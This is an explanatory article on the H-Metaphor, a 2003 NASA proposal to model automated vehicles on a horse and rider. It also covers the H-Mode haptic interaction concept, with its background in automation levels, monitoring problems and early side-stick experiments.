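# The Horse-and-Rider Metaphor and the H-Mode Concept for Cooperative Vehicle Automation

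## Levels of automation and the problem of a driver who only monitors

The H-Metaphor, put forward in a 2003 report from NASA's Langley Research Center, is a proposal to model automated vehicles, and the way people interact with them, on a horse under a rider or driver. H-Mode is the working interaction concept that grew out of it, with touch as the main channel between person and machine. Both belong to human factors, the field that studies how people and technical systems work together, and both address an older problem. A vehicle that can do much of the driving usually still has a person at the controls, and its designers have to decide what that person should do.

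### The driving task and the automation spectrum

Engineers commonly divide driving into three levels: navigation, guidance and control. When a driver comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway, she has already chosen her route and exit at the navigation level. At the guidance level, she decides whether to overtake, picks a gap in the next lane and chooses a path into it. At the control level, she turns the wheel, presses the accelerator and makes small corrections until the car is where she wants it. The British Standards Institution's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2023) follows the psychologist Michon in placing steering corrections on a scale of milliseconds and overtaking or lane choice on a scale of seconds. Route planning is slower still, and the BSI definition excludes it from the "dynamic" task.

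Frank Flemisch, the lead author of much of the H-Mode work, developed a version of this scheme with colleagues while he was at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) split guidance into two in *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors*, so their papers sometimes count four levels. The upper half covers manoeuvres that a driver would recognise by name, such as "overtake!", and the lower half covers the exact path over the next short stretch of road. The division matters for automation because a machine can be good at one level and useless at another. For example, a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane may be unable to judge whether it is a sensible moment to pass a lorry.

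How much of the work the machine does is a separate question from the level at which it does it. Earlier researchers had divided the amount of automation into discrete steps. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank put eight steps between a computer that offers no help and one that ignores the human. Flemisch and his co-workers preferred a continuous scale, which they presented in 2007 and published the following year. It runs from the human doing everything to the automation doing everything, with no sharp boundaries in between. They used the scale to describe both what is happening at a given moment ("we are driving highly automated right now") and what a vehicle is capable of. These uses are easy to confuse, but a highly automated car can still be driven by hand, and control can shift in either direction along the scale during a single trip.

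SAE International, the engineering standards body, defines the familiar levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) describe their own spectrum as a forerunner of these levels. By their account, Germany's federal highway research institute defined levels for cars in 2012, and SAE later adapted them. The spectrum and the SAE levels correspond only roughly, because SAE classifies systems largely by what the driver remains responsible for, while the spectrum shows how much the driver and the automation are each involved.

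| Region of the spectrum | Example from the period | Rough SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The driver steers, accelerates and brakes unaided | Level 0 |
| Assisted | Lane departure warning | Level 0 |
| Semi-automated | Adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, one at a time | Level 1 |
| Highly automated | Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together, driver still involved | Level 2, with more capable systems overlapping Level 3 and above |
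| Fully automated | "Cybercars", whose passenger only gives a destination | Levels 4 and 5 |

Adaptive cruise control, which appears twice in the table, holds a set speed and slows the car when it catches up with a vehicle in front.

The term "highly automated" in the fourth row has been used in different ways. In the H-Mode papers it can mean a car with only lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, a combination that Flemisch and colleagues could already find in some Japanese cars on sale in Japan and Britain. The driver of such a car is supposed to stay actively involved. Wandtner, in a later thesis on automated driving, uses the term for SAE Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road for a while and do something else. Flemisch's own usage also changed, and the 2024 paper lists highly automated systems among those in which people are largely out of operational control. A result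 from 2008 about "highly automated driving" is therefore usually about a driver with a hand on the controls, and it cannot be assumed to apply to cars that let the driver read.

### What goes wrong when people only watch

The standard argument against relying on a person to switch automation on and then monitor it comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who was writing more about chemical plants and flight decks than cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly the hard work of noticing that something has gone wrong and taking over. Removing the easy work can make this remaining work harder, for several reasons that add up.

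Manual skill fades without use, starting with fine timing. An operator who has spent months monitoring may make the process oscillate when he takes control. He also lacks a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge pointed out that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to step in at once has no time to do this. Takeovers are usually prompted by a fault, so they require more skill than normal from an operator whose skill has faded.

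People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge argued from laboratory studies of vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That figure may not hold for driving, where the scene changes all the time and the driver has other reasons to look up. In her short paper, she reasoned from older experiments and did not run her own. But her argument applies well to driving, which is harder in one respect. A driver closing on a stopped vehicle has only seconds to respond, whereas a plant operator may have minutes to diagnose a fault.

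A driver who only monitors loses situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what is likely to happen next. Part of this is knowing what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, which Flemisch and colleagues called automation awareness. When people lose track of which mode the system is in, they can act as though a different one were active, a problem known as mode confusion. Researchers first described it in airliner cockpits, and the 2024 paper reports that it now occurs in cars and trucks. More modes give drivers more to keep track of, so offering every level of automation that the hardware allows may make the car harder to use.

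Better sensors have not solved this problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined two fatal crashes of Ford cars in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Both cars were running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. In San Antonio in February 2024, one of them hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, mostly at the navigation screen by his own account, and he looked away through two warnings. His final glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds. The data recorders showed no braking or steering by him or the car.

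He had driven the car more than 11,000 miles, and the investigators concluded that he understood the system. The case therefore illustrates Bainbridge's point fairly well, since more instruction would probably not have helped him much. The investigators blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation. They also found that above 65 mph the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have only ever detected as stationary. Ford chose this design to avoid false braking, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention it, and watching the dashboard would not have revealed it. The second crash, in Philadelphia a week later, is weaker evidence about automation alone, because alcohol had impaired the driver and she was travelling about 27 mph over the limit.

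Because two crashes cannot give a rate, the NTSB turned to a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It found that cars from two manufacturers crashed no less often with Level 2 systems than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. This suggests that the added automation made driving more convenient but not measurably safer, though the comparison covered models from 2013 to 2019. Ford, however, maintains in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (2026) that its BlueCruise system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, which Bainbridge doubted people could do.

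### Supervisory, shared and cooperative control

The BlueCruise driver was exercising supervisory control, in which the automation performs the task and the human monitors it and intervenes when needed. People often call this role being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the person is steering, or "out of the loop", where the person has no part in moment-to-moment control. A supervisor with nothing to do easily slips from being on the loop to being out of it. Bainbridge described this difficulty as a paradox: automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process could perform. If she is right, one remedy is to have the person keep controlling the vehicle.

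Shared control does this by having the human and the automation act on the same control task at the same time. A recurring example in the H-Mode literature is a production lane-keeping system. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, reported that it supplied about 80% of the force needed to keep the car on the road and left the driver to provide the other 20%. If a bend needed ten newtons at the rim of the wheel, the motor would contribute about eight and the driver two. Two newtons takes very little effort, but without it the car would not get round the bend properly. The driver therefore has a physical reason to keep steering, and feels through the wheel where the car is heading.

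A driver can keep their hands on the wheel without watching the road. Several carmakers judged whether drivers were engaged only by the slight turning force of their hands on the wheel. The NTSB came to regard this method as inadequate. In an earlier crash, at Mountain View, California, it found that the driver had been playing a game on his phone while the car's Level 2 system was engaged. A car that cannot take a bend without the driver supplying part of the steering force can reasonably be expected to hold attention better than one that only checks now and then for a touch. But this is a hypothesis about how people behave, and calculations of steering force do not settle it.

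Cooperative control is a wider term that includes shared control and adds coordination of plans and manoeuvres. In the lorry example, a driver with only lane keeping who starts to pull out has to work against a motor that is still steering towards the old lane, because the system takes no account of why she is turning the wheel. Under cooperative control, the automation would register that she means to overtake, could change its own plan to suit, and could tell her if it had detected a car in the next lane. Flemisch and colleagues expected each side to adapt its strategy to the other's while the two work towards a common one. They counted the 80% system as an early example of cooperative control, which is fair, although it cooperates only in holding the lane.

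### Active controls and design metaphors

Sharing a steering task in this way requires an active control, which is a stick, wheel or pedal with motors that let the automation push, resist or vibrate against the driver's hand or foot. Drive-by-wire gives designers more freedom because it replaces the mechanical links between the control and the car's wheels with electronic ones, so software can determine what the driver feels.

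Most warnings in cars were lights and sounds, and the DLR group gave three reasons for making more use of haptic signals, which a person senses through touch, force and the position of the limbs. First, a signal in the steering wheel is delivered through the control the driver has to move. Second, unlike a buzzer, it can indicate the movement, as when a wheel that turns slightly to the left suggests steering left. Third, touch works in both directions at once, so a driver can signal that she is leaving the lane on purpose by pushing through a certain level of resistance, without having to find a button. However, the channel exists only while she is holding the wheel, so a hands-free system cannot use it while her hands are off.

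Designers still have to decide what the motors' pushes should mean and how a driver is to make sense of a machine that does more of the work at some times than at others. The driver needs a mental model, an internal picture of the machine good enough to predict what it will do. A design metaphor can supply one by applying the structure of something people already understand to something new. The computer desktop is a familiar example. Its files, folders and waste bin are modelled on an office, so a newcomer can guess that a document dropped into a folder will still be there later, without knowing how a disk stores data. The likeness has to hold only where the user relies on it, so the screen does not need drawers. The metaphor also helps the people who build the system, because programmers, engineers and psychologists can discuss one shared picture before any working version exists. Flemisch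 and colleagues called such a picture a "seed crystal", and for vehicles they chose the horse.

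## The 2003 proposal to model vehicles on a trained horse

Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, argued for modeling vehicles on a trained horse in a technical memorandum of about thirty pages. Flemisch had come to NASA Langley from Munich on a research fellowship, and his five co-authors worked there. They were proposing a way of thinking about vehicles and had no prototype or experiment to report. They closed by asking readers for comments.

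The 2003 proposal based its criticism of existing automation mostly on airliners. The driver of an ordinary car can do other things only briefly, because looking away for long interrupts the cycle of watching, steering and checking the result. Airliner automation removed that limit by taking over the steering, but it also removed the pilot's physical contact with the task. On some aircraft, including those made by Airbus, the stick was a simple spring-loaded device through which the pilot could feel only his own inputs, not what the other pilot was doing or whether the actuators had followed his command. Airlines kept such aircraft reasonably safe by training professional crews intensively and repeatedly. The proposal advised against giving the same kind of automation to people with less training, which would include nearly all drivers.

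### The cyclist and the mounted policeman

The 2003 proposal introduces its alternative with a thought experiment. You are late for an appointment and cycling through a wooded park full of people and other cyclists. You do not know the park well, so you need your map, but even a skilled cyclist cannot read a map while steering round trees, and you keep having to stop. Then you notice a policeman in the distance, visible above the crowd, who is moving quickly through the same obstacles while paying attention to the people around him. When he reaches a clearing, you see that he is on a horse.

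The horse avoids trees and people without instructions, so the policeman can look elsewhere. He also feels what it is doing through the saddle and the reins. If the horse is unsure where to go, it may slow down and look for a clear path while trying to get his attention, and he can shorten the reins and direct it himself at any time. This communication and control matter more than the horse's ability to avoid obstacles on its own. A taxi passenger can also read a map, but she can't continuously feel what the driver is about to do and has no easy way to nudge him to the left.

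Flemisch and colleagues then asked the reader to imagine a car or aircraft with the same qualities. It would detect and avoid obstacles, and the operator would feel where the automation was heading through an active joystick. In doubtful situations the vehicle would become more cautious. If the operator became incapacitated, it would manoeuvre to a safe state.

The 2003 proposal acknowledged earlier uses of the horse as a model. Besides Pegasus, the winged horse of Greek myth, it named two precursors. Connell and Viola had used the horse in 1990 as a motivation for the internal structure of a mobile robot. Zelenka and colleagues had built a guidance system for a semi-autonomous helicopter in 1996. The proposal cited only "informal sources" for the claim that the horse inspired this system too, so the evidence for that link is thin. The proposal added a detailed account of how horse and human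 communicate, and suggested applying it to vehicles in general.

### How rider and horse communicate

A rider uses her hands, legs, weight and voice, often together. To ask a standing horse to walk, she squeezes lightly with both calves. To ask a walking horse to trot, she gives a quick double squeeze. To slow down, she pulls the rein and releases it, shifts her weight slightly back and down into the saddle, and may say "Whoa". For a left turn, she squeezes the left rein and keeps steady pressure with her left calf so that the horse's shoulder does not fall into the turn. Lighter touches with her right calf keep the horse moving and stop its hindquarters from swinging out. The 2003 proposal compares this to a pilot's use of stick and rudder together to keep an aircraft's tail from skidding.

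Some of these signals are discrete, like the double squeeze, and others are continuous, like steady calf pressure. Beginners concentrate on reins and legs, but as riders improve, they rely more on small shifts of weight, which are harder to learn and describe.

The horse replies mainly through movement, which the rider feels. It also gives signals the rider can hear or see. A snort is a warning. Forward ears indicate interest if the body is relaxed and fear if it is tense, and one ear forward and one back means the horse is listening to its rider. Because the rider feels most of the horse's replies, the two can exchange a good deal of information while the rider is looking at something else.

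A car seat cannot easily reproduce all the bodily contact between rider and horse. The 2003 proposal was to start with a side stick with active force feedback, which it described as closer to driving a horse-drawn cart than to riding. A cart driver has no bodily contact with the horse, so cannot signal with weight or leg pressure, and communicates mainly through the reins, with help from the voice, a whip and sometimes a brake. A stick that pushes back against the hand can replace the reins fairly directly. Designers could add other channels later.

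Cart driving is also easier to learn, which may be just as good a reason for choosing it. The German National Equestrian Federation teaches a refined version in which the driver turns by yielding the outside rein instead of pulling the inside one. But most people who use horses for everyday work pull the right rein to go right, and they learn to drive acceptably well through informal instruction and trial and error.

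### Tight rein and loose rein

A rider can vary how much she leaves to the horse. On a tight rein she controls its movement closely, as in dressage, the sport of riding a horse through precise set movements. On a loose rein she gives it more freedom for a limited time while she concentrates on something else. She keeps physical contact with the horse throughout, so she can make small corrections or take up the reins again. The 2003 proposal's examples of loose-rein riding were cowboys roping cattle and Native Americans hunting buffalo on horseback.

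In a vehicle, tight rein means that the human directly controls the movement while the automation assists or warns. With loose rein, the automation does most of the steering and speed control, and the human stays in contact and adjusts it. Flemisch and colleagues saw many links between tight rein and ongoing work on haptic assistance in cars, aircraft and helicopters. Loose rein was the newer idea because it combined capable automation with continuous human involvement.

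They left open whether tight and loose rein should be separate modes or the ends of a continuum. They leaned towards a continuum for horses but did not choose for vehicles. Separate modes can lead to mode confusion, while a continuum has a middle region where human and automation contribute about equally and it may be unclear who is leading. They considered giving the system a "teeter-totter" characteristic, like a see-saw that does not rest level, so that control would tip towards one side or the other. They also thought tight and loose rein might turn out to be habits that people develop in using the vehicle, with no corresponding setting in the software.

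The driver could also switch between loose and tight rein by touch. A driver on loose rein might take the lead by gripping the control firmly. Other changes might need a distinct signal together with more or less force, or might happen when the driver leads the vehicle into a particular manoeuvre. A firm grip is easy to remember because people tend to tighten their hold when alarmed, but the same tendency could give control to a driver who is startled and doesn't know what to do.

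In an appendix, the authors compared the resulting style of interaction with two older ones. The main entries are these:

| Aspect of the interaction | Conventional vehicle, such as a car without cruise control | Conventionally automated vehicle, such as a late 20th-century airliner | Horse or horse-inspired vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of communication | Mainly one-way | Mainly one-way, some two-way | Mainly two-way |
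| Coding | Analogue and spatial | Mostly linguistic and abstract | Mostly analogue and spatial, some linguistic |
| Senses used | Several, including touch | Strongly visual, with some use of other senses | Several, with touch prominent |
| Importance of vision for guidance | High | High | Medium |
| Negotiation of different wills | None | Hidden and brittle, "either / or" | Open and fluid |
| Who is in the physical loop | The human, apart from low-level functions | Either human or automation on a given axis | Human and automation at the same time |

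The row on coding describes how a command represents the intended movement. A pilot tells the autopilot to fly west by selecting a heading of 270 degrees, a number that stands for the direction, whereas a rider tells the horse to go left by pulling in that direction.

The row on different wills is the most important for later work on H-Mode. An ordinary car has no plan of its own, so the driver has nothing to negotiate with it. An autopilot has a plan, but the pilot may discover it only when the aircraft does something unexpected, and he usually responds by switching the system off. A horse that is reluctant to cross a stream slows and pulls away from it. The rider feels this before the horse refuses, and she can insist, try another crossing or trust the horse's judgement.

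The last column describes horses, which riders can check against experience, but it also serves as a specification for vehicles that nobody had yet built. The 2003 paper also cautions that the table's list of separate features cannot convey how the whole interaction feels. It advises curious readers to ride a motorcycle, drive a car with cruise control and ride a horse.

### A vehicle that looks after itself

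Flemisch and colleagues used the horse as a model for the vehicle's automation as well as its controls. Their central requirement was that the vehicle should be able to operate safely and purposefully by itself. When nobody is giving it directions, it should seek a safe condition, for example by stopping or avoiding danger. The cruise control of the period, by contrast, would hold its speed whether or not anyone was paying attention.

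To behave in this way, the automation has to combine information about the surroundings, the vehicle's mechanical condition, and the intentions and involvement of the person at the controls, then choose a path that balances possible dangers against what that person wants. It should normally do what the person wants. If it has good reason not to, the person should be able to sense intuitively how serious the situation is and what the automation proposes to do. The 2003 proposal calls this "transparency of will".

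Flemisch and colleagues spent several pages on the anatomy of horses to show that horse-like behaviour does not need human-like reasoning. A horse can see almost all the way round itself, which helps it to detect predators. But it has a blind spot just in front of its feet, so at speed it relies partly on what it saw several strides earlier. Horses are poor general problem-solvers, yet people have trusted them with their lives on dangerous ground. The researchers concluded that engineers should concentrate on the limited range of situations that matter for immediate safety and for the vehicle's intended use. They thought that early 21st-century technology could probably support simple systems of this kind, and that comprehensive horse-like intelligence would take longer.

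The proposal also drew on the herd behaviour of horses. Horses tend to follow one another, and aircraft might similarly space themselves on the approach to a busy airport, or cars might platoon, which means driving in a closely spaced column. A traveller between cities might join a "herd" on the motorway and leave the merging and spacing to the vehicles. Because each vehicle would respond mainly to its neighbours, no central controller would need to manage every detail. The proposal warned that groups controlled in this way can behave in ways nobody intended, and used a stampede as the example of what to avoid. This is the loosest part of the comparison, because a shoal of fish would have illustrated most of it equally well and it has little to do with how one person handles one vehicle.

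Their ideas about long-term adaptation are more central. Unlike a conventional vehicle, a horse learns as its rider does, and their relationship can improve or deteriorate. The proposal drew on the riding teacher Mary Wanless, who described a "spiral of increasing tension" in which a horse that gets inconsistent signals becomes rigid and may start to ignore them. With consistent signals, horse and rider both relax. A vehicle might similarly adjust its expectations to a particular driver over months of use.

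The 2003 paper also envisaged a standard touch "language" that would work across vehicles, so that someone could move from a car to an aircraft without starting again. Adaptation to individual drivers conflicts somewhat with this aim, since a car that has adjusted to one driver's light touch may surprise whoever borrows it. The paper recommended concentrating first on direct physical interaction and leaving long-term adaptation for later. It also used the breaking-in of young horses as a guide to developing and testing a vehicle in stages.

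Flemisch and colleagues also ruled out a replica of a horse, with legs and ears, and a temperamental vehicle. Nor did they want the vehicle to run routinely without a human operator, although it might have to in an emergency such as the operator's collapse. This last exclusion separates the H-Metaphor from the driverless car. The technology might overlap a good deal, since both need a machine that can avoid obstacles by itself, but Flemisch and colleagues wanted that ability to support a person who remains involved.

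### How far the likeness holds

If people need years to ride well, a horse seems an odd model for a machine that anyone should be able to use. *Coordination dynamics of the horse-rider system* (2005), which compared an expert rider with a novice, gives this objection some support. The expert moved in close synchrony with the horse, and the horse's trunk moved more regularly under the expert than under the novice. The paper concludes that such synchrony takes extended practice. It also suggests that horse and rider may communicate effectively by touch through their points of contact, which is the part of the comparison that H-Mode depends on most.

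Flemisch and colleagues conceded that riding requires substantial training, and said that any automated vehicle would require some. They wanted to keep the principle of communication by touch and drop the parts of riding that are cryptic or counter-intuitive. Cart driving shows that this is possible with real horses, at least for simple purposes, but only trials with drivers could establish whether a vehicle built on the same principle would be easy to drive.

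Horses also bolt, buck and shy at harmless objects. The 2003 paper mentioned Bellerophon, the rider whom Pegasus threw, and said that horses need vigilance even on routine outings. It therefore took the good, well-trained horse as its model and insisted on a minimum level of capability and reliability. That is a sensible goal, but not a method for reaching it. Trainers get a horse used to strange objects so that it learns to ignore the harmless ones. Engineers have to make the same distinction in software, which can err by braking for shadows, as a nervous horse shies, or by failing to brake for a real obstacle, as the BlueCruise car in San Antonio did.

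The need for vigilance also weakens the story of the policeman. The 2003 proposal was meant to let drivers attend to navigation, conversation or even the scenery while staying vigilant. It assumed that touch would keep a driver aware of the vehicle while her eyes were elsewhere. That may be true of an experienced rider on a familiar horse, but for drivers it was only an assumption in 2003, and it bears directly on Bainbridge's doubts about people who monitor machines.

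Another difficulty is that few drivers have ever ridden a horse. The computer desktop worked for office workers who already knew desks, whereas most people know horses from films. "The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction" answers that the horse is the best example of transport with non-human intelligence that people in almost any culture can understand. This is plausible for the general idea, since nearly everyone knows that a horse will try not to walk into a tree. It is less convincing for the feel of the reins, because the paper also says that the intended quality goes beyond words and that people can experience it by riding or driving real horses.

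The objection is weaker if the metaphor is mainly for designers. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2007), in *Prospective Engineering of Vehicle Automation with Design Metaphors*, distinguished the horse, which was the inspiration, from H-Mode, a "haptic-multimodal language" for driver and vehicle. A driver could then learn the language by using it, without ever thinking about horses. Whether people learn it easily has to be tested in experiments, and Flemisch, Goodrich and Conway (2005), in *At the crossroads of manually controlled and automated transport*, reported the first results from a simple version.

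Another difficulty is whom the vehicle should protect. A horse that avoids a ditch to save its own legs also protects its rider, but the same horse may pass comfortably under a branch that is too low for her. The 2003 proposal says that a vehicle should weigh threats to its own well-being and "presumably the well-being of any occupants", and the word "presumably" shows how little guidance the horse gives here. A car has no instinct for self-preservation, so its designers must decide how to rank the occupants, the vehicle and the people on the pavement, and they would rightly put the vehicle last.

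### Donald Norman's version

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist known for his books on design, brought the comparison to a wider audience in *The Design of Future Things* (2007), a book about smart machines for general readers. Flemisch and colleagues had quoted him in 2003 on the need for more intelligent controls and better communication with their users. Learnlets' review, *Norman's Design of Future Things* (2013), reports that he used horse and rider as an example of the relationship between a person and an aware partner, and that he discussed loose-rein and "close-rein" (tight-rein) control.

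Experientia's *Donald Norman on the design of future things* reproduces long passages from a draft of Norman's opening chapter, which explains why animals appealed to him. Norman argued that people and machines do not really converse. People issue commands and machines issue signals, in two separate monologues. Real dialogue depends on shared knowledge and history, which he thought a human and a machine could never have. He therefore gave up on the machine as a team-mate and suggested treating it somewhat as we treat animals, which are intelligent but understand the situation differently, with each side sometimes obeying the other. He found the comparison useful partly because it shows how limited the understanding between driver and vehicle will be. Flemisch and colleagues were more hopeful about a growing bond between the two.

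Norman was also wary of partial automation, the range in which H-Mode was meant to operate. In a keynote abstract for a driving conference in July 2007, he called it confusing, frustrating and dangerous, and proposed using technology to augment people's abilities "in a symbiotic fashion". In an interview the following month for Ergoweb's *New Book Probes the Machine*, he said that cars should either be fully automated or only inform the driver, preferably through vibration or natural sounds. He reasoned that untrained and distracted drivers might have one second to respond. He also predicted that cars would eventually drive themselves and that people who loved driving would go to special places to do it, as horse riders do now.

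Loose rein is hard to place in this scheme. It leaves most of the driving to automation that still needs a person, which is the arrangement Norman feared. But it also lets that person continuously feel what the automation is doing, without spoken announcements, which is close to what he asked for.

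## The first touch signals, tried on a one-dimensional simulated vehicle

The 2003 proposal did not specify what a driver's hand would feel. An exploratory study, begun at NASA Langley and later extended at DLR, first investigated this with a simulated vehicle that could move only forwards and backwards. The driver controlled it with an active side stick. Flemisch and colleagues presented the results in 2005 and called them preliminary. *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept* (2006), by Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues, outlined the procedure and the resulting signals.

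The participants were "a small but broadly representative group" of likely users, but their number isn't given. The researchers first interviewed them about the horse comparison and what they would expect from a vehicle built on it. According to Goodrich and colleagues, the participants accepted the idea overall and understood intuitively what such a vehicle could do and what problems it might raise. This partly answers the worry that few drivers have ridden a horse. But it is easy to like an idea in an interview, and the part of the study in which participants used the stick was more useful.

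### Three tasks with one stick

The first task was to start and stop the vehicle. The second was to keep a chosen distance behind a lead vehicle. A display marked deviations from that distance with triangular zones, where risk increased, and rectangular zones, where the danger was significant. The driver and the automation sometimes had different zones, so they could aim for different distances and had to resolve the conflict through the stick. In the third task, the driver switched between tight rein and loose rein.

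During the second and third tasks, participants also did a secondary task, which simulated the divided attention of real driving. This was a sensible addition because the 2003 proposal had only assumed that touch would work under such conditions. However, the 2006 paper gives no scores for either task, so it is unclear how well participants managed both at once.

Leaving out steering made the design problem much simpler. There were no bends or lanes, and the automation could only speed the vehicle up, slow it down or hold its speed. The team could therefore work on what a push or a vibration should mean before dealing with roads.

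### The theatre technique

At first there was no automation to test, so a member of the research team played its part, using a second side stick behind a curtain. An electronic link between the two sticks let the participant feel what the team member was doing with his.

The method is a version of the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which an experimenter simulates an intelligent computer system, often from another room, with or without the participants' knowledge (*Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*). The name comes from the story, in which a man behind a curtain operates a seemingly powerful wizard. *The theater-system technique* (Schieben, Heesen and colleagues, 2009) traces the approach to speech recognition research, where a person could stand in for a computer that did not yet understand speech.

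The H-Mode researchers told participants about the confederate from the beginning. They kept the curtain open during training, so participants could see him, and closed it when they assessed the signals. Hiding him throughout might have produced more natural reactions to a machine, but the researchers mainly wanted participants to say what they expected the vehicle to do and to help improve it, which is easier without having to keep him secret.

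The theatre also made signals easy to change. If a participant expected a stronger push, the confederate could push harder on the next run, whereas a programmer would have had to rewrite and check the software. The core design team first invented signals in the theatre, and other team members tried and refined them. The team then built selected features into working software prototypes.

The researchers next asked participants in the theatre what they would expect the vehicle to do in a given situation. Participants then drove without any training, in "naïve runs", before the researchers taught them the signals and compared these with their expectations. This order matters because people who have learned what a signal means can no longer say what they would have guessed. After the training, participants assessed the design twice, once with the confederate and once with the software prototypes.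 Finally, the team adjusted the design to better match participants' expectations.

The confederate in the theatre is a person, who can sense hesitation through the linked stick and respond sensibly to things nobody planned for. Software has only measurements of force and position and a set of rules, so a signal that works between two people may fail between a person and a program. Assessing the prototypes as well as the theatre gave some protection against this weakness, but only for the features the team had built into the prototypes.

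### A small vocabulary of touch

Goodrich and colleagues called the result a "first draft". It included several kinds of signal, and rules for whether the driver or the automation should take priority when the two conflicted.

The stick vibrated to convey both the level of danger and the degree of automation. The team called this the "Alive" vibration, which suggests the small movements a rider feels from a living horse. Combining the two messages saves the driver from learning separate signals, but if a stronger vibration can mean either that the automation is doing more or that something is wrong, she needs another cue, such as a change in rhythm, to tell which it is. Real vehicles also shake, and the NASA team planned a further simulator study of how motion, turbulence and stray cockpit vibration would affect such signals.

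Pushing was more direct. When the vehicle approached danger, the automation pushed the stick away from it. In the one-dimensional vehicle, a driver closing on the vehicle ahead feels the stick push backwards, which means "slow down", and she can comply by letting her hand move with it.

The double tick, two short pulses on the stick, was the signal for a step change in speed or distance. It resembles the quick double squeeze a rider uses to ask a walking horse to trot. A steady push can vary in strength and last as long as the disagreement does, whereas a double tick is brief and conveys a single request. The DLR group later used ticks, vibrations and corrective forces in cars, and Flemisch and colleagues arranged them to occur in that order as a vehicle drifted out of its lane.

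Drivers on loose rein could also fine-tune the automation by adjusting its target values. Suppose the automation is keeping a gap of 30 metres and the driver would prefer 27. With fine-tuning, her pressure changes the target, so the automation keeps the gap at 27 metres after she stops pushing. Without it, the vehicle would drop back to 30 metres.

### Settling on a distance

The distance task combined several of these signals. In one situation, labelled "Ice", the driver and the automation had different goals. The 2006 paper does not give the forces, but an example with invented numbers shows how such a disagreement could work out.

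Suppose the driver wants to follow the vehicle ahead at 20 metres, but the automation has detected ice and so targets 40. Pushing the stick forwards makes the driver's vehicle go faster than the one ahead, pulling it back makes it go slower, and holding it in the centre keeps the gap constant. The driver starts at 40 metres and pushes forwards. As the gap shrinks, the automation pushes back harder and the driver eases off. If both apply the same force per metre of distance from their target gap, the forces cancel at 30 metres. The stick comes to rest in the centre and the gap stays there. If the automation applies twice as much force per metre, the gap settles at about 33 metres.

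Neither side has to keep pushing. The driver may notice the resistance, look up from her secondary task and see the ice. She then relaxes her hand, and the vehicle drops back to 40 metres. Or she may see that the road has been gritted and keep pushing. Well-designed automation could then treat her persistence as a sign that she knows what she is doing and reduce its resistance. Goodrich and colleagues called this a "haptic negotiation to find the best compromise".

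A compromise is not always the best result, however. If stopping safely on the ice takes 40 metres, a compromise of 30 metres is dangerous. If the automation has misclassified a wet patch as ice, the driver gives up 10 metres unnecessarily. She can feel the direction and strength of the automation's input through the force in her hand, but she has to look at the road or a display to find the reason for it. The vocabulary therefore needed priority rules as well as forces, and those rules have to depend on how serious the danger is and on the automation's confidence in its assessment.

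### Changing reins by hand

To move from tight to loose rein, the driver first led the vehicle into the manoeuvre she wanted it to continue. In the distance task, for example, she could bring the vehicle to a suitable gap and hold it there. This gave the automation a clear task to take over, much as a driver with ordinary cruise control reaches the speed she wants and presses a button to keep it.

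The team had three variants of the handover. In one, the driver relaxed her hand on the stick. In another, she gave a distinct "yes" signal. The third combined the two.

Relaxing the hand is the closest to riding and takes the least effort. A horse can also infer from slack reins that its driver is paying less attention. But people also relax their hands when they are tired or reaching for a drink, for example, so the automation might take over unasked. The opposite error is probably worse. A driver relaxes, assumes that the automation has taken over, and turns to something else when it has not. A "yes" signal makes the driver's intention clearer but is one more thing to learn. Requiring both should prevent most accidental handovers, though it is slower and gives the driver two steps to get right. The first draft kept all three variants as possibilities.

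The driver returned to tight rein by gripping the stick firmly and, if necessary, giving a "no" signal. This takes less preparation than changing to loose rein, which makes sense because a driver usually has more time to hand over control than to take it back. The "no" could help distinguish a driver who means to take over from one who has only tensed up, but a driver may not have time to give it in an emergency.

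The automation also has to distinguish a firm grip from the light pressure a driver uses for fine tuning, since both come from the same hand on the same stick. The driver presses lightly to adjust the target slightly while the automation carries on, and grips firmly to take over the lead. If the threshold for a firm grip were too low, the automation would hand back control when she only wanted to close up by a few metres. If it were too high, she would have to struggle with the stick when she most needed control. People also differ in strength, so one setting might not suit everyone.

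### How the participants responded

The signals matched most of what the participants expected. Goodrich and colleagues reported "a few glitches" and some new design ideas, and judged the prototypes "quite intuitive" for their stage of development. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary users could understand a small set of touch signals, at least with some training. It is weaker evidence that they could do so without training, because the researchers' overall judgment covers trained participants as well as the runs without training.

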